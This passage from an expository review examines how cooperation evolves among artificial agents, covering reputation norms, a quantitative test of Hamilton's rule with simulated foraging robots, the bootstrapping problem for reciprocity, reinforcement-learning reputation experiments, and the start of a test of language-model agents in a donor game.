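With b = 5, c = 1 and e = 0.05, f is about 0.78, so observers forgive nearly four refusals in five. A donor who refuses then saves 1 and loses 1 in expected future help. This fixes the flaw in image scoring, where a discriminator lost by refusing a defector. Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search had missed this solution because it covered only norms with fixed verdicts. But because the gain and loss are equal, an agent has no positive incentive to follow the norm either.

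The same framework covers agents that rely on their own experience and agents that combine it with what they see of others. In a population of 50 with the same payoffs and error rate, Generous Scoring needs only about a 0.6% chance that a pair will meet again, while direct reciprocity needs 20%. Reports about third parties extend cooperation in this way only if they are wrong less than 40% of the time. Schmid and colleagues proved that wherever agents can sustain full cooperation by mixing the two sources, they can also sustain it with either pure direct reciprocity or Generous Scoring.

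A population also has to reach the cooperative equilibrium. Universal defection is always an equilibrium in this model too, and cooperative agents that rely on reputation earn high payoffs only once they are common. When random strategy changes exceeded about one per generation across the whole population, cooperation through reputation declined quickly, while cooperation through direct reciprocity barely declined.

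### Help without judgement

Agents don't need opinions of each other for upstream reciprocity, since an agent that has received help passes it on to the next agent it meets. The difficulty is that the agent may not get enough help back to cover its cost. Suppose agents meet at random and 90% of those who receive help pass it on. In a group of 10, a favour that one agent passes on has a 50% chance of coming back to it before the chain breaks. When b = 5, that gives an expected return of 2.5, which covers a cost of 1. In a group of 100, the chance is about 8% and the expected return is only 0.42. More than 96% of recipients would have to pass help on to cover the cost in a group that size. Defectors make this harder, because they receive as much help as anyone else and end every chain that reaches them.

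Martin Nowak and Sébastien Roch (2007) found that upstream reciprocity could evolve in combination with direct reciprocity among agents arranged in a line who interact with their neighbours. Experiments with people are consistent with this. Horita, Takezawa and colleagues ran a chained gift-giving game with large groups over a long period and found that cooperation didn't last (*Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity*, 2016).

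Whitaker, Colombo and colleagues (2016), in *A Dominant Social Comparison Heuristic Unites Alternative Mechanisms*, proposed a rule that keeps reputations but seems to require very little judgement. A donor checks whether the recipient's score is similar to, higher than or lower than its own. It can help or refuse in each case, which gives eight possible heuristics. These competed in populations of 100 agents, with each agent acting as donor about 50 times per generation. The winning heuristic was to help those at least as reputable as oneself. Under this rule, an agent that stops giving falls behind the others in reputation, and they stop helping it.

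Under image scoring, the heuristic sustained cooperation only when the cost was at most about a quarter of the benefit. Versions of standing and judging adapted to graded scores kept cooperation at nearly 90% even when the cost was 85% of the benefit. When only one agent in ten used the heuristic and the rest were defectors, the defectors died out in about 99% of runs under either of these two norms.

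These successes depend a lot on the norms. Under the adapted version of standing, a donor loses a point for refusing anyone at least as reputable as itself, and under judging it also loses one for helping anyone less reputable. Donors following the heuristic avoid exactly these acts. Whitaker and colleagues noticed this match and suggested that it may explain why standing and judging work, but it also means that much of the heuristic was already built into the assessment rule. The image-scoring result is better evidence for the heuristic itself, but it covers a much narrower range of costs.

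The scores were also public. In some runs, Whitaker and colleagues made donors misread a recipient's score, and cooperation under standing and judging persisted at error rates of 5%. But those donors were misreading a common score, and C and D don't have one. In Robohub's *How cooperative behaviour could make artificial intelligence more human* (2016), Whitaker suggests that such findings could help drones and driverless cars decide how generous to be. The vehicles would still need a trusted record of scores and a rule for updating it.

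### What has to be shared, and whether it has to be human

Agents that depend on reputation can disagree a good deal about individuals, but there must be some connection between their opinions. Otherwise, a good reputation with one observer doesn't help an agent with the next. Even under Generous Scoring, which requires the least of observers, they must all count help in an agent's favour. Norms that excuse justified refusals also require observers to have similar opinions of recipients. In practice, then, agents need a shared rule unless help can be repaid directly or the group is small enough for favours to return to the giver through others.

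The theory does not require the rule to be a human one. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) writes an assessment rule as a function that takes the agent's reputation, its opponent's reputation and the agent's action, and returns a new reputation. The model's learning agents choose actions from a table of numbers and don't need to know what "good" means. Swapping the words "good" and "bad" throughout the rule, and in the donors' instructions for using it, would not change any payoff.

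Payoffs limit which rules can work. The five verdicts common to the leading eight came from a mathematical search that took no account of what people approve of, though most people would probably find them reasonable. A population of machines under public assessment would have reason to adopt them even if nobody had ever written about morality. The three verdicts on dealings with bad agents are less constrained, so agents could settle them by convention, as countries settle which side of the road to drive on. However, Hilbe and colleagues' results suggest that some conventions withstand noise far better than others.

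A single developer can give all its agents the same three verdicts. Agents from different developers may not share them, and the language models that Pires and colleagues tested differed most on how to treat people with bad reputations. If some observers are people, the agents' rule must be close enough to theirs that both recognize a justified refusal as justified.

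## Can robots evolve altruism with no norms at all?

Agents that depend on reputation must at least roughly agree on what counts as good behaviour. Kin selection can favour help between relatives without such agreement, even if they never judge anyone. Engineers and biologists in Lausanne tested this on foraging robots that had 33 genes each and couldn't tell one another apart.

### Hamilton's rule

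The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when kin selection favours altruism. The condition is

rb > c.

As in the donation game, c is the helper's cost and b is the recipient's benefit, but both are now amounts of fitness, which for an animal means offspring and for an evolving robot means copies of its genome in the next generation. Relatedness, r, measures how much more genetically similar the two are than a pair drawn at random from the population. It is 0 for strangers and normally 1 for clones. (If copies of one program make up the entire population, they are identical without being related in this sense.)

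Floreano, Mitri and colleagues illustrate the rule in *Evolution of Altruistic Robots* with an example from the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. Brothers have r = 1/2, so a gene that makes its carrier die for a brother can spread if the brother's fitness rises by more than twice what the carrier loses. For a cousin, with r = 1/8, the cousin's fitness has to rise by more than eight times the carrier's loss.

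In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, a gene for helping spreads only if relatedness, r, exceeds 0.2. Each time an agent helps, it loses 1 and the recipient gains 5. If r is 0.25, the helper's own genes gain 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, more than the 1 it loses, so the gene spreads. Between first cousins, r is 0.125 and the gain is only 0.625, so the gene declines.

The rule can hold even if agents don't know who their relatives are. Floreano and colleagues point out that help only has to reach relatives more often than it would by chance, as it will if families live together in a nest.

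### Making relatives out of clones

Biologists have found Hamilton's rule hard to test quantitatively because they can seldom measure b and c, even in bacteria. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) avoided this problem by setting both values themselves.

The experiment used simulations of Alice, a two-wheeled robot measuring 2 × 2 × 4 cm. Eight robots shared a square arena 50 cm wide with eight food items, and a robot could score by pushing an item to the one white wall. Each robot had six sensors, which detected food, other robots and the colour of the walls and fed a neural network with three hidden neurons and three outputs. Two outputs set the wheel speeds, and the third determined whether the robot kept or shared an item it had delivered.

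The genome had 33 genes, each a whole number from 0 to 255 that set the strength of one connection in the network. The same small network controlled both how the robot steered and whether it shared, and no single gene coded for altruism.

A robot that kept an item earned c points. If it shared the item, it earned nothing and the other seven robots split b points equally. This is the donation game with seven recipients, where the cost of giving is the c points the robot gives up.

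Each population had 1,600 robots in 200 groups. Every group foraged ten times, for 60 seconds each time, and each robot's chance of passing on its genome was proportional to the points it had collected. Waibel and colleagues ran this cycle of selection, recombination and mutation for 500 generations.

To control relatedness, they built the groups from clones. They picked the founders of each group at random from the previous generation, so the founders were no more alike than any other robots, and then copied some of them. Take a group with three copies of one genome, three of another and two of a third. There are 8 × 7 = 56 ways to pick one robot and then another member of its group. In 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 14 of them, the two are clones. The chance that another member is one's clone is therefore 14/56, or 0.25. The other groups work the same way:

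| Copies of each genome in a group of eight | Chance that another member is a clone | Intended r |
|---|---|---|
| All different | 0/56 = 0 | 0 |
| 3, 3 and 2 | 14/56 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6, 1 and 1 | 30/56 = 0.54 | 0.5 |
| 7 and 1 | 42/56 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 56/56 = 1 | 1 |

Strictly, r also depends on how likely two robots from the whole population are to be clones. In a population of 1,600, that chance is so small that it lowers the fourth figure only from 0.75 to 0.7492.

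These are averages, and individual robots can do better or worse. Suppose again that b = 5 and c = 1, in a group with copies in the proportions 3:3:2. When a robot with two clones shares an item, it loses 1 and each clone gets 5/7, or 1.43 in total. A robot with only one clone also loses 1, but its clone gets just 0.71, so its genes would do better if it kept the item. But the robot has no way to detect this, and its genome could as easily have ended up in one of the larger sets. The average robot in the group has 1.75 clones, which receive 1.25 between them, and this equals rb.

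Waibel and colleagues combined the five levels of relatedness with five values of c/b. The lowest value was 0.01, and the rest matched the four positive levels of relatedness. Relatedness was therefore greater than c/b in 10 of the 25 combinations, smaller in 11 and equal in 4. They evolved 20 separate populations for each combination. Running all the trials with real robots in a single arena would have taken about 950 years.

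### When the robots shared

The level of altruism was the proportion of delivered food items that robots shared. It began at about a half, because the first genomes were random. After 500 generations it depended on whether r was above or below c/b:

| | Combinations | Proportion of food shared | Variation between populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| r greater than c/b | 10 | close to 1 | 0.018 |
| r equal to c/b | 4 | about 0.5 | 0.204 |
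| r smaller than c/b | 11 | close to 0 | 0.015 |

The last column gives the variance between populations, scaled so that different average levels can be compared. It was more than ten times as high where r equalled c/b. In that case a genome loses as much by sharing as its copies gain, so selection favours neither behaviour and the level of sharing changes by chance. Some populations drifted towards sharing and others away from it, while the average stayed near its starting level.

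With c/b at 0.01, robots shared nearly everything in every group that included some clones. Unrelated robots shared almost nothing, although each shared item would have given the rest of the group a hundred times what the giver lost. A large benefit to others had no effect on selection when those others shared no more genes with the giver than the average robot did.

Mutation kept producing a few robots that behaved differently, so populations never reached exactly 0 or 1. Populations got closer to these limits when r and c/b were further apart, because selection was then stronger.

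Hamilton's original derivation assumed that genes have small effects and act independently, but neither assumption held for the robots. Over 40% of the medium-sized single mutations that Waibel and colleagues introduced changed the number of items a robot collected by more than a quarter. In nearly 60% of cases, a mutation's effect depended on the state of another gene. Hamilton's rule still predicted where altruism would evolve, which is encouraging for applying it to neural networks, where one connection usually affects several behaviours.

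The test was easier in another respect, because costs and benefits were additive. An item was worth the same however many robots shared and whoever received it, whereas in nature the value of help often depends on how many others are helping. In theory, the rule should hold when costs and benefits are additive, and the robots' complex genetics was the main thing that might have made it fail.

The experimenters also decided who competed with whom. Robots shared food within their group, but all 1,600 competed for places in the next generation, so a group of clones that did well could leave more descendants at the expense of other groups. If every group had been limited to eight descendants, the clones would have been competing only with each other and could have gained nothing by sharing.

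According to MIT Technology Review, Martin Nowak objected that the study "tells us nothing" about whether Hamilton's rule makes correct predictions for real organisms. Nowak had argued against the rule elsewhere, but his objection is reasonable for biology, where researchers aren't given the values of b and c. It has less force for robots, because an engineer who evolves a team of them chooses the payoffs, the groups and the method of selection.

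### Tokens that take two robots to move

The same laboratory had already evolved altruism in a task where robots had to work together. In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) put ten simulated robots in an arena with six small tokens and four large ones. A robot could push a small token to the white wall by itself, and only that robot got a point. Pushing a large token there took at least two robots, but every member of the team then got a point, including those that had not helped.

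A robot that pushed a large token therefore got no more from it than from a small one, even though the large one took more effort. A teammate could collect a small token and still get its point for the large one. Teams of clones evolved to collect a larger proportion of the large tokens than of the small ones, whereas teams of unrelated robots collected most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones. These results came from 20 runs, each with 100 teams and 300 generations.

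The clones' behavior was less clearly altruistic, in the strict sense, than the food sharing in the 2011 experiment. In the 2009 study, Waibel and colleagues describe a robot that pushes large tokens as falling behind teammates that don't. West and colleagues would ask whether it also does worse than if it had done something else, which depends on how long it takes to find a partner and how many small tokens are left. In the 2011 experiment, a robot that shares a food item gets nothing for it, so the loss is clear.

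Floreano and colleagues removed the ambiguity in a simpler simulation of 20 artificial ants. A small food item was worth 1 to the ant that carried it home. A large item was worth 0.8 to every ant in the colony, so an ant that worked on large items gave up 0.2 each time. Fewer than 10% of ants became altruists when the ants in a colony were unrelated and the best individuals reproduced. Altruists gradually became dominant in colonies of clones.

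They also came to dominate in colonies of unrelated robots when the experimenters scored each colony as a whole and bred from the best colonies. In the 2009 experiment, unrelated teams that were selected as teams also went for the large tokens. An individual that falls behind its teammates loses nothing, because only the team's total counts. Unrewarded help can therefore evolve without relatedness among robots that don't judge each other. But team selection was inefficient. The unrelated teams collected more large tokens without scoring significantly better overall, probably because selecting whole teams let poor genomes survive alongside good ones.

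In another variation, Waibel and colleagues first ran 300 generations in which each large token gave five points to each of the two robots that pushed it and none to the others. Unrelated robots readily evolved to push large tokens, since this earned them more points than collecting small ones. The experimenters then went back to giving every robot one point per large token. By generation 500 the robots were collecting a larger proportion of small tokens than of large ones, and the team's total score had fallen, because their cooperation had depended on the direct reward. Some robots still pushed large tokens, but only because their simple controllers couldn't reliably tell the two sizes apart.

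Whether clones do better depends on the task. In an arena with only large tokens, the best clone teams scored up to 70% higher than teams of unrelated robots, partly because each robot had to adapt to only one kind of partner. With only small tokens, teams of unrelated robots selected as individuals did best. A team of ten different robots tries out ten genomes at once, while a team of clones tries out one. When Waibel and colleagues equalized the number of genomes and trials, the unrelated teams' advantage disappeared.

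### Signals, and tests on real machines

Sharing information can also put a robot at a disadvantage. Floreano and colleagues put ten larger robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source, both of which gave off red light. A robot could tell the two apart only once it reached one, but it could light a blue ring that others could see from a distance. Only eight robots fitted round the food, so a robot that lit its ring there risked losing its place.

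Signalling evolved in teams of clones and in teams of unrelated robots selected as teams. In these teams, being able to produce light improved foraging by 7% to 17% compared with robots whose light rings were disabled. Unrelated robots selected as individuals never evolved useful signals, and being able to produce light slightly reduced their performance.

The teams of cloned robots that were selected as teams evolved two codes. In 12 of 20 runs, robots lit up near food and moved towards blue light. In the other 8, they lit up near poison and avoided blue light. The first code worked better, but no population that had established the second switched to it, because a robot that changed its signal or its response alone would have been misunderstood. Robots can therefore settle on a shared convention without a human example, but this convention only covers what a light means and gives them no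 way to judge whether another robot has behaved well.

The experiments differ in how much they used physical robots. For the signalling task, Floreano and colleagues ran most of the evolution in simulation, then repeated it once on real robots under each condition. For the token task, the experimenters evolved the controllers in simulation and then transferred them to real Alice robots. Waibel's doctoral thesis, *Evolution of Cooperation in Artificial Ants* (2007), devotes a chapter to this transfer.

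The 2011 test of Hamilton's rule ran entirely in simulation. Waibel and colleagues modelled the robots' physics in detail and relied on their earlier work to show that evolved controllers behave similarly in real robots. That is reasonable support for the foraging behaviour. The decision to share involves no physics because it only determines how the computer allocates points.

Accounts of these experiments can mislead readers. Scudellari, in *Kindly robots*, describes inch-long robots evolving to help each other "in a Swiss laboratory". Winfield (2024), in the specialist review *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, mixes up two of the experiments, crediting the token-pushing study with confirming Hamilton's rule quantitatively and listing ten physical robots as its medium. The quantitative test was the food-sharing study, which varied r and c/b separately and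 used no physical robots for its results.

### Why this is not reciprocity

Reciprocity requires agents to remember their partners or to know their reputations, and the food-sharing robots could do neither. They all looked the same, they started each trial in random positions, and their networks had no memory. A robot could sense that another robot was nearby but not which one it was, so it couldn't return a favour or refuse a robot that had kept its food. It also couldn't sense when others had shared with it, which rules out upstream reciprocity. No robot had a reputation, because nothing it did affected how the others treated it.

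The way the experimenters formed groups took the place of reputation. In groups with many clones, the benefits of sharing went disproportionately to robots that also carried the genes for sharing. A discriminator produces a similar bias by checking its recipient's record. With the clones, the bias came from the makeup of the group, so they would have shared just as freely with a defector that an experimenter had added.

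Every item a robot shared benefited the other seven equally, whether they were clones or strangers. Robots with more relatives around them evolved to share more with everyone. Press reports often implied, incorrectly, that the robots chose whom to help. Big Think reported that they became more likely to share with close relatives, and Engadget wrote that they "decided to give to others with similar genetic makeup". Scientific American's *Robots Evolve to Look Out for Their Own* described them as sharing food "with another robot".

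To pick out relatives, the robots would have needed some sign of kinship, and such signs can be exploited. Floreano and colleagues discuss the standard example, in which altruists have a green beard and help only others with green beards. A mutant that grows the beard but never helps gets help without giving any, and its descendants take over. The food-sharing robots were safe from this cheating because they ignored appearance.

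The press release headline *Robots learn to share, validating Hamilton's rule (w/ video)* (2011) is also misleading, because the robots evolved to share rather than learning to. They did not need to understand kinship, costs or benefits. Taken literally, the headline could suggest that a robot had discovered the advantages of generosity through experience, which would be much closer to reciprocity. Robots that can remember past partners are a separate case.

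In the same press release, Floreano said the team had extracted an algorithm to "evolve cooperation in any type of robot" and was using it to help flying robots form swarms. The claim is plausible for robots with a single designer, who can copy them, group the copies and decide which ones to keep. It doesn't extend to unrelated robots, such as two delivery robots from competing companies, whose separately evolved controllers would give them an r of about zero. In the experiment, unrelated robots kept their food even when a robot that shared would have lost only a hundredth of what the others gained. Such robots would need some prospect of help in return, so they would have to remember each other or have access to a record of what each had done.

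## Can agents that start from nothing discover reciprocity?

André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, gave simulated robots a memory of their partners' past behavior and tested whether reciprocity would evolve. The robots stayed in the same pairs throughout a trial, so this was a test of direct reciprocity, which should be easier than indirect reciprocity because each robot only has to keep track of one partner.

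### Robots with a memory

Two robots shared an arena one metre square with two food items, and a robot's fitness was the number of items it ate. Now and then a robot got stuck and turned from green to blue. Without help, a robot broke free at the same rate as it got stuck, so it spent about half its time unable to eat. If its partner came within a centimetre and stayed there, the stuck robot broke free five times faster, but the partner lost foraging time.

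Each population had 100 robots. A robot's genome, which was random at the start, set the 182 connection strengths of its small neural network. In the first experiment the robots had no memory. André and Nolfi ran 10 simulations of 500 generations in which every robot worked with a clone of itself, and 10 in which it worked with random partners. The clones evolved to stop foraging and free a stuck partner. The unrelated robots became efficient foragers and almost never helped.

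Some help happens by accident, so André and Nolfi also tested the best robots with an invisible partner. Clones helped about four times as often when they could see their partner as when they couldn't. Unrelated robots helped about a seventh as often when they could see their partner, which means they had evolved to keep away, probably because a robot that bumps into a stuck partner has trouble getting clear of it. As with Waibel's food-sharing robots, help evolved between clones but not between unrelated ones.

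The next robots had one more input neuron, which held the proportion of past occasions on which the partner had freed them. This value started at its maximum, so a new partner counted as helpful. In 10 simulations of 2,000 generations with unrelated partners, reciprocity never evolved. The robots helped about as much as those without a memory (the small difference wasn't statistically significant), and how much they helped didn't depend on what they remembered.

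### The bootstrapping problem

Perhaps the network was too simple for reciprocity, or reciprocity didn't pay in this arena. To check the first possibility, André and Nolfi bred reciprocators artificially, adding to a robot's fitness when it helped with its memory neuron fully on and subtracting when it helped with the neuron off. After 1,500 generations they had a robot that helped only partners with a good record. They then measured how well it did against a selfish robot:

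| | Selfish partner | Reciprocating partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish robot's payoff | 152 | 160 |
| Reciprocator's payoff | 147 | 173 |

A lone reciprocator does slightly worse than the selfish robots around it, but reciprocators do better than selfish robots once they make up more than about 27% of the population. When André and Nolfi inserted an average of one ready-made reciprocator per generation, reciprocity persisted in all 15 simulations. Random fluctuations in such small populations presumably carried the reciprocators past the 27% threshold.

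So reciprocity could survive in this arena, but it couldn't get started. A reciprocator has to notice that its partner is stuck, drive over without ramming it, wait, go back to foraging afterwards, and do all this only for a partner that has helped before. A few robots in the evolved populations had some of these abilities, but these robots had low fitness. Some were so strongly attracted to their partners that they neglected foraging, and others collided with their partners and couldn't get away.

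Most complex abilities evolve through small improvements that are each beneficial. For example, a robot that steers slightly better finds slightly more food. Reciprocity helps only when enough partners already reciprocate, so until then selection doesn't improve a rudimentary form of it. This is called the bootstrapping problem. André and Nolfi bred 62 reciprocators while also selecting for similarity to the selfish robot, and even the closest differed from it in 15 places in the genome. They didn't examine every possible genome, so a reciprocator with fewer differences may exist, but none evolved in their populations.

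Game theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that one mutation turns a defector into a complete reciprocator. When André and Nolfi simulated three types of agent (selfish, reciprocating and always helpful) under that assumption, reciprocity did evolve. It came and went in populations of 100 and became the most common behaviour in populations of 10,000.

Two other experiments gave the robots a head start. In one, all robots began as unconditional helpers with unrelated partners, but helping declined before conditional helping evolved. In the other, robots worked with a clone half the time and a random partner the other half, and the clones were removed after 1,000 generations. In theory, robots might first have used help as a sign of kinship and then kept rewarding it after the clones were gone. But helpfulness stopped varying between robots, so it couldn't show which partners were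 kin.

André has argued elsewhere that reciprocity can evolve gradually if agents already cooperate a little for selfish reasons and benefit more from cooperating when their partner does too, as when two robots carry a load that neither can lift alone. A robot would then benefit from matching its effort to its partner's from the beginning. André and Nolfi did not test this.

Indirect reciprocity probably has a worse bootstrapping problem than direct reciprocity. It needs both donors that respond to reputation and observers that assign reputations in a useful way, and neither is very useful without the other.

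### How learners come to refuse

Programs that learn from reward can try helping and see what happens, so they don't depend on lucky mutations. Many reputation experiments use Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimates of how much reward each action brings in each situation, such as helping an agent in good standing. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, occasionally tries one at random, and adjusts the estimates after each reward.

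Smit and Santos (2023), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Systems of Indirect Reciprocity*, point out that a cooperative agent may be the donor several times in a row before it is a recipient, and so learn that helping only lowers its payoff. They dealt with this delay by crediting each gift to the recipient's most recent action as a donor.

An agent can still go wrong under the updating rule from their later paper. After each reward, the agent updates the value of its action by adding 10% of the reward to 90% of the old value. Suppose b = 5 and c = 1, and an agent values helping at 0.5 and refusing at 0.3. It helps twice before anyone helps it, and the value of helping drops to 0.35 and then to 0.215. Refusing now has the higher value, so the agent refuses the next recipient, and the value of refusing drops to 0.27. If a donor that ignores reputation then gives it 5, the agent credits the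 gift to its refusal, and the value of refusing rises to 0.74.

At first, no agent has learnt what a reputation means, so having a good one brings no benefit. Agents that refuse to help anyone keep what they would have given away. Once all agents refuse, no single agent can gain by starting to help.

### What designers added

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, gave Q-learners a good norm, stern judging, from the start. Ten agents met in random pairs and each decided whether to help the other, while a central judge assigned reputations. Evolutionary models predict 70% to 75% cooperation in these conditions when b = 5 and c = 1. The learners cooperated hardly more than they did under a useless norm that assigned everyone a bad reputation. Even when b was ten times c, cooperation reached only about 40%.

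Part of the difficulty is that the labels mean nothing to an agent at first. Under stern judging, agents can also cooperate by helping those labelled "bad" and refusing those labelled "good", in which case everyone ends up labelled "bad" and gets help. Either convention can sustain cooperation, but a population split between the two fails to cooperate consistently.

Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to include some non-learning agents that help only those labelled "good". The other, which they call introspection, was to mix into an agent's reward what it would have earned by playing against itself. If the self-play part has weight h, and the agent would treat itself as it treats its partner, then helping instead of refusing changes its reward by hb − c. With b = 5 and c = 1, helping increases the reward when h is above 0.2, whatever the partner does. This is Hamilton's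 rule again, with h in place of relatedness, so the altered reward removes much of the dilemma before reputation has any effect.

With b = 5 and c = 1, they obtained these results:

| Who assigns reputations | Fixed reciprocators | Introspection | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central judge | none | no | about the same as with a useless norm |
| Central judge | 20% | no | reliable |
| Central judge | none | yes | up to 75% |
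| Central judge | 5% | yes | at least 90% |
| The agents | none | no | agents don't learn to cooperate |
| The agents | 50% | no | 30% among learners |
| The agents | 50% | yes | 80% |

In the last three rows, a randomly chosen agent judged each encounter, and the agents had to learn how to judge as well as how to act. They received no reward for judging well. With both remedies in place, they settled on image scoring about 75% of the time, which is some evidence that learners can arrive at a norm themselves. But half the population consisted of fixed reciprocators, and introspection made helping attractive anyway. Image scoring might not have lasted without this support, because it penalises justified refusals.

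In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) did not change the reward, but supplied a fixed norm and public reputations. Each run had 50 Q-learners, 45 in a majority group and 5 in a minority, and lasted 250,000 interactions. When help was worth ten times as much to the recipient as the helper gave up (b/c = 10), learners under stern judging cooperated nearly as much as theory predicts, while several other norms that are stable in theory did much worse. At lower ratios, the result depended heavily on how many agents started with Q-values that already favoured helping only those in good standing.

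Smit and Santos found mathematically that the same combinations of norm and strategy were stable at every ratio from 1.2 to 10. The cooperative equilibrium therefore existed in the harder games too, but the learners often failed to find it. Stern judging, the most reliable norm for these learners, also needs public reputations, which the researchers supplied.

Cooperation has sometimes come more easily. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024), agents contributed to a common pot, which was multiplied and shared out. With reputations and a helpful norm, they soon learnt to contribute, and kept contributing even when each would have gained by holding back. No agents had to be programmed to always cooperate, but the designers supplied the norm.

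Agents can also overcome this difficulty through imitation, by copying a successful strategy whole instead of learning it piece by piece from their own rewards. In *Collaboration among computational agents through indirect reciprocity*, agents chose from several ready-made norms, read one another's histories from a blockchain (a shared, tamper-resistant record) and copied the agents that did better. They converged on one norm, and cooperation was almost perfect under stern judging.

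### Following an action through other agents

Recent learning methods try to make the value of a good reputation easier to discover. LR2, the method in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), multiplies an agent's reward by a factor that depends on its reputation among its neighbours. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of LR2 for comparison. In that version, an agent with the best possible reputation keeps its whole reward, one with a neutral reputation keeps half, and one with the worst keeps nothing. A good reputation is then valuable even if every donor ignores it. Song and colleagues object that the designer has already decided that a high reputation is desirable.

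Lin and colleagues left the reward unchanged. Their learner watches the other agents, builds a model of how they judge and give, and uses it to calculate how giving slightly more would affect its own later income. Suppose giving 0.1 more raises its record by 0.08, and the next donor responds by giving it 0.06 more. With b = 5 and c = 1, the learner gives up 0.1 and gets back 0.3, so it should give more. It learns how to rate donors by the same method.

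This method reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation, whereas LR2 did no better than the standard methods when the task required discrimination. But the agents around the learner already followed a norm, so it discovered only that reciprocity was beneficial among agents that already practiced it. André and Nolfi's robots had no established norm around them.

Song and colleagues tried training agents without an established population. In their method, COOPER, each agent learns both how to judge others and how to act on its judgements. Ten agents start with a neutral opinion of everyone. Each combines its opinions with those of its neighbours in a social network, decides how to treat its current partner, and then revises its opinion of that partner based on their last two encounters. Training uses rewards to adjust both the judging rules and the behaviour, so an agent keeps a way of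 judging if it leads to decisions that earn high rewards. Song and colleagues report that when all the agents learnt this way, cooperation and a common norm emerged together on several kinds of network.

This comes closer to starting from nothing than the earlier experiments with Q-learning, but the training also penalises an agent for departing from its neighbours' average opinion. Song and colleagues say that a norm has emerged when the agents' ways of judging become consistent, and the penalty encourages that consistency. It doesn't specify which acts to approve of, so the agents could still develop the content of the norm themselves. Agents can also meet the same partner again and remember what happened, so some of the cooperation may be direct reciprocity.

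### Cooperating with one's own kind

*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) started with much more capable agents. They have theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want and believe from what they do. Each "Bayesian Reciprocator" values its own payoff plus every other agent's payoff multiplied by p, the probability it assigns to that agent also being a Bayesian Reciprocator. If helping gives the recipient b and takes c from the helper, it is worth pb − c to a Bayesian Reciprocator. With b = 5 and c = 1, the agent helps when p is above 0.2. It begins with p = 0.5 for everyone, so it helps strangers.

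It revises p whenever it sees someone act. The other types it considers are selfish agents, which value only their own payoff, and altruists, which value everyone's payoff equally. Suppose that each has a starting probability of 25%, that actions go wrong 2.5% of the time, and that everyone already knows what type the recipient is. Bayes's rule then gives these beliefs after a single observation:

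| What the donor does | Belief that it is a reciprocator |
|---|---|
| Helps a reciprocator | about 66% |
| Refuses a reciprocator | below 5% |
| Helps a selfish agent | below 5% |
| Refuses a selfish agent | about 66% |

If a belief above 20% counts as a good reputation, these judgments match those of stern judging. The agents arrive at this norm without anyone programming it in. It follows from their preference for helping only their own kind, because an agent that helps a selfish one must be an altruist or have made a mistake. As the agents observe more, their beliefs become more certain and a single odd act matters less.

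Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues put all three types into populations of 10 and let agents copy those with higher payoffs. The costs, benefits and available actions changed between encounters, so a fixed rule such as "do what your partner did last time" wouldn't have worked. When agents never met the same partner twice, selfish agents did best if few others could see their actions, and reciprocators became the most common type as more actions became visible to everyone. Reciprocators could withstand errors in which more than 20% of actions were accidental, but selfish agents took over when observers misread 7.5% or more of actions. Reciprocators assume that everyone saw the same thing, which isn't true when some observers misread an action.

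Evolution changed only how many agents there were of each type. The designers wrote the reciprocator's utility function, the list of types it considers, its initial trust in strangers and its method of inference. An agent could also become a complete reciprocator in a single step, so the bootstrapping problem never arose. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that the benefits of cooperation may have driven the evolution of theory of mind. Their simulations show that a complete theory of mind can spread, but a partly developed one might do no better than André and Nolfi's clumsy helpers.

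### What emerged and what was built in

| Study | What the designers supplied | What emerged |
|---|---|---|
| André and Nolfi | A memory of the partner's help | Help between clones, but no reciprocity |
| Anastassacos and colleagues, central judge | Stern judging, with fixed reciprocators, introspection or both | Helping according to reputation |
| Anastassacos and colleagues, agents as judges | Fixed reciprocators and introspection | Image scoring and helping according to reputation |
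| Smit and Santos (2024) | A fixed norm, public reputations and a rule for crediting gifts | Helping according to reputation, most reliably under stern judging |
| Lin and colleagues | A population that already followed a norm | One learner's near-optimal response to it, both in giving and in rating donors |
| Song and colleagues | Exchange of opinions and a penalty for nonconformity | A shared norm and cooperation |
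| Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues | A complete reciprocator and its rivals | The spread of the reciprocator |

Agents can learn to use reputations, and in three of these studies they also learnt how to assign them. In Lin and colleagues' study, the learner did so among agents that already followed a norm. In the other two, the designers made agreement or generosity more likely. Song and colleagues penalised nonconformity, while Anastassacos and colleagues added fixed reciprocators and altered the reward. None of the studies produced reputation-based help among untrained agents that learnt only from the game's payoffs, without a norm, example or pressure to agree.

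## Do language-model agents build up reciprocity over generations?

Language-model agents have already learnt from human text, which contains plenty of advice on returning favours and a fair amount of game theory. In December 2024, Vallinder and Hughes published the first detailed test of whether such agents become more cooperative as they pass strategies on. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. Each model had five runs of ten generations, and between generations the six richest of the 12 agents passed their strategies on to six newcomers.

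### What a donor could see

Every agent started with 10 units and alternated between giving and receiving. A donor saw the recipient's holdings and a chain of up to three past donations. For example, if A was the recipient in round 4, the donor saw what share of its holdings A had given B in round 3, what share B had given C in round 2, and what share C had given D in round 1. The donor saw none of A's other actions. The prompt also repeated the donor's own one-sentence strategy.

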